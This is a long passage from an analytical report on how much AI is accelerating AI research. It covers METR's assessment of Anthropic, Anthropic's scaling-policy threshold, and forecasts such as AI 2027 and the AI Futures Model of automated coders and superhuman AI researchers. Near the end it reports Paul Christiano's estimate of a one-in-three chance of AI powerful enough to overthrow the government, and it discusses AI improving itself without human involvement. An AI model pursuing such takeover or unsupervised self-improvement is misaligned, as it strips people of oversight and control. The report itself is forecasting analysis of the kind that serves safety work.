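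Either way, AI's contribution so far has mostly been to help people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The assessment is therefore evidence that partial automation can speed up progress noticeably, which is the modest reading of the argument for short timelines. It doesn't show what AI would do in charge of the research. (By the simple economic models, a doubled pace implies that researchers are working several times as fast.)

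### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence behind them. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR also published no figures for individual stages of training.

Despite these gaps, readers can see the AECI results and how much they vary with the method. They can't see whether pretraining methods improved as quickly as reinforcement learning did, which would help show how broad the acceleration was. They also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more to the argument that AI will soon transform the world than the past year's rate of progress does.

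Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though by how much was "hard to say exactly". His agreement is some evidence that METR didn't misread the redacted data, but he helps run the company that redacted it.

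### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has its own reason to measure the pace. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
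2. The cause is plausibly AI automating research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A threshold based on acceleration can give a warning before AI can do all the research. Anthropic had argued that its models couldn't automate research, but METR criticised its February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that a model could speed research up enough to be dangerous without fully automating it.

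By August 2026, tests of individual tasks had become less useful for judging the risk from automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy, and that the company still rated the risk "low" but with less conviction than before.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, although its private estimate was just under 2. It thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in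 any of these estimates, yet the public wording placed Anthropic below its own threshold of 2.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic moved closer to this view in early November, when it told investors in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

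Some of this disagreement is about what the threshold means. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's August statement as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while METR's figure of 2 compares the present with the past. By the arithmetic above, METR's numbers give a speedup of about 2 compared with the past and about 1.7 compared with work without AI. Anthropic was probably still short of the threshold in October if AI has to cause the whole doubling, but had probably reached it if it is enough that progress has doubled and AI is the main cause.

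The result also depends on the starting point. The policy compares current progress with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, while METR used the average over 19 months that may have been slow. A faster starting point would lower the result. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable on METR's central estimate, but the public evidence is not enough to establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

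### OpenAI's index and the rest of the industry

If AI is speeding up AI research in general, progress should also be accelerating at other companies. OpenAI has begun to track this with its own index, the "OpenAI ECI". Its report of 18 November 2026 lists the index under research outputs, next to lines of code and numbers of experiments. Of the three, only the index measures how good the resulting models are.

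That distinction addresses a caution from OpenAI, which said in September that it expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of activity because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. If researchers run three times as many experiments and the index keeps rising at its old rate, the extra experiments are either producing little or only making up for gains becoming harder to find. If the index also speeds up, at least some of the extra activity is improving the models.

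A comparison of the two companies' indices has to use changes in slope, because a point on one may not equal a point on the other if the benchmarks differ. Similar changes at both companies still wouldn't show that AI caused them, because both could have adopted the same new training method, as happened with reasoning models. Each company's change would need the same analysis of causes that METR attempted at Anthropic.

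METR's time horizons, which cover public models from several companies, show no clear new acceleration during 2026. The doubling time in November was about 110 days, between METR's two January estimates of 131 and 89 days. Horizons were growing very fast, but they already were before agents took on much of the work at AI companies. METR also changed its tasks in the meantime, and unreleased models might show a different trend.

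Revenue is a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks, since customers pay for what they find useful. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of revenue did, which doesn't require either company to have grown faster than before.

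Combined growth can speed up a lot even if neither company's growth rate changes. Suppose one company starts with $9 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 6.9-fold in the third. A combined measure of capability could be misleading in a similar way if a company that had been improving faster all along took the lead.

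### How far the result can be generalised

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train models on. Models might improve twice as fast at repairing code but no faster at choosing a research programme. METR was uncertain about the link between AECI and broader real-world ability, and warned that training aimed too closely at benchmarks could have inflated the estimate.

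This limitation matters more for premise 4, which concerns abilities AI still lacks, than for premise 3. Much of the engineering in AI research consists of well-specified tasks, so faster progress on them can feed back into that work even if it is slow to reach medicine or management.

The faster trend is also limited to one year at one company, and its leading models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues also describes the research abilities of public models as "getting harder to measure". Another year of results would help distinguish a lasting change from a good run of models, but only if researchers can build harder tests quickly enough.

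Nearly everyone involved also has something to gain or lose. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share offering in history, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, and it supports the call that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for the industry to slow down. But admitting that progress had doubled would mean admitting that the company had met its own warning threshold. Because these motives conflict, they don't show whether the published figures are too high or too low.

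METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. It relies on AI companies for access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. During the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

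Mowshowitz observes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so there is less reason to suspect that METR found what it had hoped to find. He also notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence inside Anthropic apparently changed the minds of people who had expected much less, and several forecasters shortened their timelines after reading the public version.

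## Forecast models of when coding will be fully automated

METR's findings at Anthropic changed several published forecasts within days, because those forecasts come from models that extrapolate the current pace of AI progress. The most detailed models, from the AI Futures Project, predict when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding, then estimate how much longer it will take to automate the rest of AI research. Since April 2025, the predicted dates have moved several years later and then most of the way back, sometimes because AI progress surprised the forecasters and sometimes because they found a mistake in their model.

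### AI 2027's milestones and method

The AI Futures Project uses these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Code so well that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman coder | Match a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each |
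| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, with research taste as good as the best human researcher's |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all intellectual work |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

The story in *AI 2027* centers on the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later because they gave some weight to much later dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Co-author Scott Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario.

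The simpler of the two models behind the scenario extrapolated from METR's time horizons. AI could then complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, and the model assumed that this length would double every 4.5 months. The forecasters had to guess a superhuman coder's time horizon. One chose a month and a half of work, about 10 doublings away, and Eli Lifland chose ten years, about 16 doublings away. At a steady rate, AI would reach the first horizon in a little under four years and the second in a little over six.

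The forecasters also gave about a 40% chance to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the wait falls to about 29 months for the shorter horizon and 37 for the longer one. The model also includes AI speeding up its own development, which shortens the wait further.

### titotal's critique

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of these models. The most serious fault concerned the faster curve. If doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, they add up to

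4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

no matter how many there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years. Even if AI had started with a horizon of one nanosecond, the curve would have produced a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. METR's measurements of what AI could do hardly affected the answer.

A curve that reaches infinity may be reasonable. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so at some point the horizon has to grow without limit. But this argument doesn't support choosing 10% over 3%, or expecting the change this decade, and the original model included no uncertainty about the 10%.

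The critique also ran the model backwards, which implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the model's own forecasters had guessed that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The critique then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted very closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters preferred their second model, which began by predicting when AI would master the research benchmark RE-Bench. They published a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates they chose by judgment.

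Lifland checked the critique for errors and agreed with some of it, though not with its general view of forecasting. His revised model gave the 10% figure a range and moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later, to 2030 in the preferred model. The critique and revision show that the early dates came mostly from the forecasters' assumptions. Those dates could still be right, but the simulations gave little extra reason to believe them.

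### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, with three stages.

The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model first estimates how much effective compute such an AI would require, originally by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, and then estimates when a company will have that much. It accounts for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's help along the way.

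In the research taste stage, the Automated Coder writes the code while people still make the hardest choices about experiments. The length of the stage depends on how much the faster coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is, and how quickly it improves. The stage ends when AI's taste equals the best human researcher's.

In the acceleration stage, AI does all the research. Coding gradually matters less, because even perfect coders have to wait for chips. The model's results therefore depend heavily on whether better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. With Lifland's median values, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, though doublings would get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In *AI 2027*'s model, each doubling took about 30% less time. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take 26 months at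 the new model's rate and just over three months at *AI 2027*'s.

The new model also includes growth in the supply of chips, so AI can still reach superintelligence if better research taste isn't enough. In some simulations, AI gets there a few months after people drop out of the research. In others, progress speeds up briefly, then slows until more chips are available.

### Five years later, then eighteen months earlier

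With Lifland's median values, *AI 2027*'s time-horizon model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, using the faster curve. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Experiments require chips as well as researchers | 1 year |
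| Companies add chips and staff more slowly | 1 year |
| Other estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |

The old model had left out two of the main objections to a fast speed-up. It ignored experiment compute, and it assumed that twice the research effort would double the pace of progress forever, as if ideas never got harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help. So most of the delay came from repairing the model, and only a little from new evidence about AI. (Compared with the steady curve, the delay was a little over three years.)

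The forecasters' own expectations moved less than the model's forecast. At the time of *AI 2027*, Lifland already expected a superhuman coder in 2030, because he suspected that its model had undiscovered mistakes. Kokotajlo wrote that the new model clashed with his intuition that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he mostly went with the model.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both forecasts about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had stayed on METR's faster trend, and METR's enlarged set of tasks made that trend steeper. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4.

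He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. He based the change on a judgment about one model, since nobody has measured what horizon would be long enough.

This uncertainty was one reason the forecasters looked for other methods. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two. One extrapolates the trend in coding uplift, and the other the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on how many chips a company reserves for customers, and forecasters still have to guess how much a company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder.

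All three methods gave similar dates, slightly earlier than in spring. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, though he had chosen the numbers for all three. The post acknowledges that the forecasters may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his values for it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had reached similar dates.

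### The simple uplift model

The forecasters give uplift the most weight, and the simplest version takes only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model extends the amount above 1:

months to an Automated Coder = T × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values in August were a current uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20, and 5 months for T, the time that (uplift − 1) takes to double. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

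| Current coding uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months | 71 months |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The current uplift has such a large effect because the calculation subtracts 1 from it. Uplifts of 1.04 and 2 become 0.04 and 1, which differ by a factor of 25. That is 4.6 doublings, or nearly two years. The final uplift matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months.

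The lowest uplift in the table comes from METR's follow-up trial, and the highest is the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported in November. Using 12 in this model would put the Automated Coder only four months away, but the model's final uplift of 20 is meant to be a true speed-up in coding, while the 12 is the staff's own estimate. Kokotajlo had chosen 2 when Anthropic's survey gave about 4, partly because he thought people overestimate their own uplift. Halving the 12 in the same way would put the Automated Coder about ten months away. The 12 also came from staff using unreleased models, and it may describe their research as a whole rather than their coding.

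The doubling time has a similar problem. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

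The first survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and a small error in its result would greatly change the estimated growth rate. If everyone in both surveys had overestimated their uplift by a fifth, the true uplift would have risen from 1.04 to 3.3. The amount above 1 would then have doubled every five or six weeks, though from a lower starting point.

A high uplift also doesn't guarantee that AI can work without people, as a reader commented under the AI Futures Project's post. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people have to do the rest. Coding would be 20 times as fast, but a company that dismissed its engineers would never finish a program. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises toward a ceiling above 100%, so AI must eventually be able to do them all. This is probably true in the long run, but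 it doesn't help much in predicting whether the last few per cent will take months or years.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa's February 2026 model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It treats coding and research taste as one kind of work and tracks f, the share of AI research that AI can do. People do the rest, so Amdahl's law gives an uplift of 1/(1 − f), which is 100 at 99% automation.

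The share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. Kwa guessed that going from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With a value near the middle of that range, going from 50% to 99% takes about 390,000 times as much. Kwa assumed that algorithms were improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, 390,000-fold growth takes five years.

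In the full model, growth in staff and chips slows after 2029, while automation speeds up the research. Kwa also put the automated share in January 2026 at only 25% to 50%. The median date for 99% automation was 2032.

Kwa deliberately made several cautious assumptions. The model leaves out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, full automation and any extra gain from superhuman research taste. Most simulations still produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. If that's right, short timelines don't depend on the most dramatic parts of the AI Futures Model. But Kwa made educated guesses about the share of work automated in January 2026 and how quickly it would grow, and warned against putting much weight on the exact date.

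METR's most useful finding may be that the larger model's forecast for the Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 if one parameter changes, which is how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. This is the same assumption that titotal had criticised in *AI 2027*, and it is very hard to measure because curves that fit past data equally well can soon diverge. Kwa suspected that more direct measures, such as uplift, would narrow the range, and the AI Futures Project added uplift six months later.

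### The forecasts of November 2026

After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's values, had given this less than a 4% chance. At that time, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028. Now all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

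Their methods gave these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much uplift each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation of research at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
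| Extending staff estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the hardest to trust because the forecasters got it by discarding at least 96% of Kokotajlo's simulations and keeping only those that had predicted such a large speed-up. This makes sense if the model is basically right and only its numbers were wrong. But when something happens that the model gave such a low probability, the model's structure or the measurement may be wrong. The forecasters tried to work out where the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

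The other methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since they rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. If extra experiment compute caused much of the company's acceleration, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, then AI's contribution was smaller than 1.7-fold and several of the dates should be later.

Cotra and Todd made simpler extrapolations that month. Cotra started from her estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. If that speed-up keeps compounding, she wrote, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year, though a shortage of chips or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could prevent this.

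Todd extrapolated Anthropic's records of how much research Claude leads. According to Mowshowitz, this projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line from Claude's share in February 2026 (under 1%) to its share in August (26%) would reach half in February 2027 and everything a year later, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points would reach half by October 2026. "Leading" a task still involves human supervision, so the company might still need its researchers even if Claude's share reached 100%.

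The AI Futures Project also looked beyond the two milestones in AI research, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment doesn't cover this step, because AI could automate its own development and still lack data about other kinds of work. The objection is good, since the AI Futures Project had itself described its model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. The November evidence therefore supports an earlier date for automated research much better than it does for the automation of other work.

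### How earlier forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project also compares events with *AI 2027*'s predictions and adjusts the remaining dates to match. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027 become 28, and the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, they become 35 months, and it arrives in early 2028. This calculation assumes that coding ability will lag as much as the scenario's predictions do on average, including those about revenue and computing power.

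In August, the speed-up of AI research was much further behind the scenario's schedule than most of the other measures. The forecasters had decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they originally thought, so the speed-up had further to go. Three months later, METR's assessment put the same part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Such a quick reversal is better explained by how little anyone could measure inside AI companies than by a sudden change in AI.

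The scenario's time horizons have held up worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario's predicted curve with records of real work at OpenAI and Google, and found that the predicted horizons for 80% success were more than 110 times as long as the actual ones. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

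If real work lagged by a constant factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam found that the gap was growing, which would mean a longer delay. The comparison matters less for the newer forecasts than for *AI 2027* because the newer ones rely mainly on uplift, and an agent that often needs help can still save its user a lot of time.

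Forecasts made outside the AI Futures Project were more often too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest behind. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd in March 2025. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18. Unexpectedly fast progress makes the most optimistic forecasters look best, so this period can't show whether they have better judgment or had simply always expected AI to move fast.

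## What researchers and forecasters expect

Forecast models depend on many numbers that their builders chose by judgment, so it helps to know what other researchers and forecasters expect. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 collected their predictions. AI has since improved enough that some of these can already be checked.

### Eight researchers in 2024

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. Two were pessimistic, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected agents that could code and run an experiment from a plain-language description, and that might do half or more of the researchers' work.

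All eight thought engineering would come first. Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D*, sorts the tasks by how hard the researchers thought they would be to automate:

| Easier | Unclear | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a first version of the code | Planning an experiment in detail | Choosing research directions |
| Debugging | Making an existing system more efficient | Interpreting results |
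| Monitoring training runs | Organising training across many chips | |

The harder tasks take up little of a researcher's time, but a project can fail if someone does them badly.

The two most optimistic researchers made the most accurate forecasts. By late 2026, little more than two years later, agents at the leading companies were writing code and running experiments from such descriptions, though they still needed help with many of the longer tasks. The researchers underestimated AI's ability to improve efficiency, which is now one of its best skills, as Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code shows. They were right that choosing research directions would take longer to automate.

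Some of their doubts had little to do with how capable AI would become. Two said researchers may need to know the details of the code to understand their own results. Three thought agents might need so much computing power that a laboratory would rather use it for experiments. Another problem was that when an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't easily tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

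Owen also showed the researchers two sample tasks, one of which was to change how a model's attention mechanism works and test the result. Six of the eight said AI that could do such tasks would significantly automate their work, but six also doubted that AI would be able to do them soon.

According to Owen, respondents to a much larger survey, by Grace and colleagues, tended to agree that AI research would be among the harder occupations to automate fully, whereas in the argument for short timelines, it is automated early. The two views are compatible if a large speed-up requires much less than full automation. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, but the survey is a poor guide to dates because individual answers ranged from years to centuries and the results varied with the wording of the questions.

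### Nine hundred times the labour

The interviews that Forethought published in 2025 skipped the question of when. The five researchers imagined the same company that Davidson and Houlden modelled, with 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies had their own chips. The researchers then estimated how long a given amount of progress would take:

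| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 30 years in 10 | 1.5, rising to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3, rising to between 5 and 10 |

Even the most optimistic of them expected 900 times the labour to make progress only 20 times as fast. Most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

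The estimates differ mainly because the researchers disagreed about how much today's laboratories waste. Researcher 5 thought that eliminating bugs would make experiments 5% faster, while researchers 3 and 4 thought it would make them two to five times as fast. Estimates of the gain from dividing chips and staff better between projects ranged from 5% to a hundredfold. The argument for a large gain was that human companies communicate poorly and spend effort on work of doubtful value, while the argument for a small gain was that they already manage their chips very carefully.

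Researchers also disagreed about how much there is to gain from better research taste. One argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a laboratory that found more of them could gain a lot. The TasteVal results slightly favour the second view, since the best models now need less experiment compute than experts, but the experiments were small.

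### METR's pilot study

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025). They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress three times as fast.

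The experts' median was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that by 2027 AI would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. So most of the gap came from different expectations about how good AI would get, rather than about what would follow. A high score on RE-Bench would have changed few forecasts, because many participants already expected one by 2027.

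A probability of about 20% may seem low if AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects, but the deadline may partly explain it. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so if progress ran at twice the old pace in 2027, it would have to run at four times the old pace in 2028 to average three times that pace. Someone who expected progress to triple in 2029 could still answer "unlikely". When asked to assume instead that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

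Superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the effects on the world. They considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed that AI progress became three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided on whether a tripling meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme effects.

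This is a disagreement about premise 4, the step from faster AI research to a transformed world, and better measurements inside AI companies won't settle it. The figures are also uncertain, because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR suspected that some participants had understood the definitions differently.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Public forecasts in 2026 were often much more aggressive, but they were about different things:

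| Who | What AI would do | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Build its own successor with no human involvement | End of 2028 | Over 60% |
| OpenAI | Do research under human supervision | March 2028 | None given (a goal) |
| Patel | Match the best human AI researchers | A couple of years | None given |
| Patel | Match the best experts in every field | 2030 | None given |
| Kokotajlo | Surpass every human expert after an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
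| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | 10% to 20% |
| Erdil | Achieve full automation | 2040 | 50% |

In May, Jack Clark argued in Import AI that AI can already do much, perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. Like Anthropic, he thinks progress is mostly incremental, so even an uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly than a creative one. He expects the first demonstration of this to involve a smaller model, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

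Clark's evidence is stronger for AI automating engineering than for AI doing research without people, as he partly acknowledges. PostTrainBench tests how well agents can improve small open models through further training. The best agents scored 25% to 28% that spring, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' own developers had trained. Nothing had clearly surpassed "Move 37", a surprising move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in a 2016 Go match, and Clark counted this as weak evidence against AI creativity. That doubt looks weaker now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, although solving a stated problem is different from finding a new one.

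Pachocki predicted OpenAI's date along with the research intern's, according to The Information. Fortune says the planned system could set its own research questions, which goes well beyond what the intern can do. But OpenAI still expects people to supervise it, so the goal is less ambitious than Clark's milestone. The company might also miss the date because of safety or security problems rather than a lack of ability. It says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and in summer 2026 it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident.

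Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed the most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In his November essay, he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within months. Progress in mathematics impressed him most, as models went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research similarly rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the Transformer. Researchers knew before 2017 that attention, its central mechanism, was useful, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the whole design two years earlier.

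Patel still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they learn poorly. He changed his timeline because he expected automated research to fit a great deal of progress into a single year, which is the argument for short timelines in its simplest form.

In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, said his biggest disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo was about whether better AI could keep speeding up research by many orders of magnitude while the supply of chips and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

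Erdil's two figures are consistent because his timeline depends on whether the explosion happens. If it does, he expects change within about three years; otherwise he expects full automation to take much longer, so his median is 2040. His dates have also moved earlier since 2025, when he told Patel "around 2045" for AI that could fully replace remote workers, though this may not be quite the same milestone.

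The alignment researcher Paul Christiano falls between Erdil and Kokotajlo. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Greenblatt's forecast and METR's measurement

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic later implied a factor of about 1.7.

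That is well above Greenblatt's range, but the measurement is uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, and AI still caused 80% of the increase, the factor would be about 1.2, as he predicted. His forecast was probably too low, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

In *My picture of the present in AI*, published in April, Greenblatt explained why he distrusted higher estimates of how much AI helps. People tend to ask how much longer their current work would take without AI, and he thinks the answer might be 3 to 20 times. But they have shifted towards tasks that AI does well, including some that aren't very valuable. He prefers to ask how much faster people would have to work to be just as happy without AI. His answer was 1.6 times for engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the AI Futures Project, he privately estimated 1.7 times for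 all research labour.

He assumes that algorithms supply 70% of AI progress and that labour has a weight of 0.55. On those assumptions, AI could make progress 1.7 times as fast by October only if it made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which is double his private estimate. He may have been about right in the spring and then underestimated how quickly better models would raise researchers' productivity.

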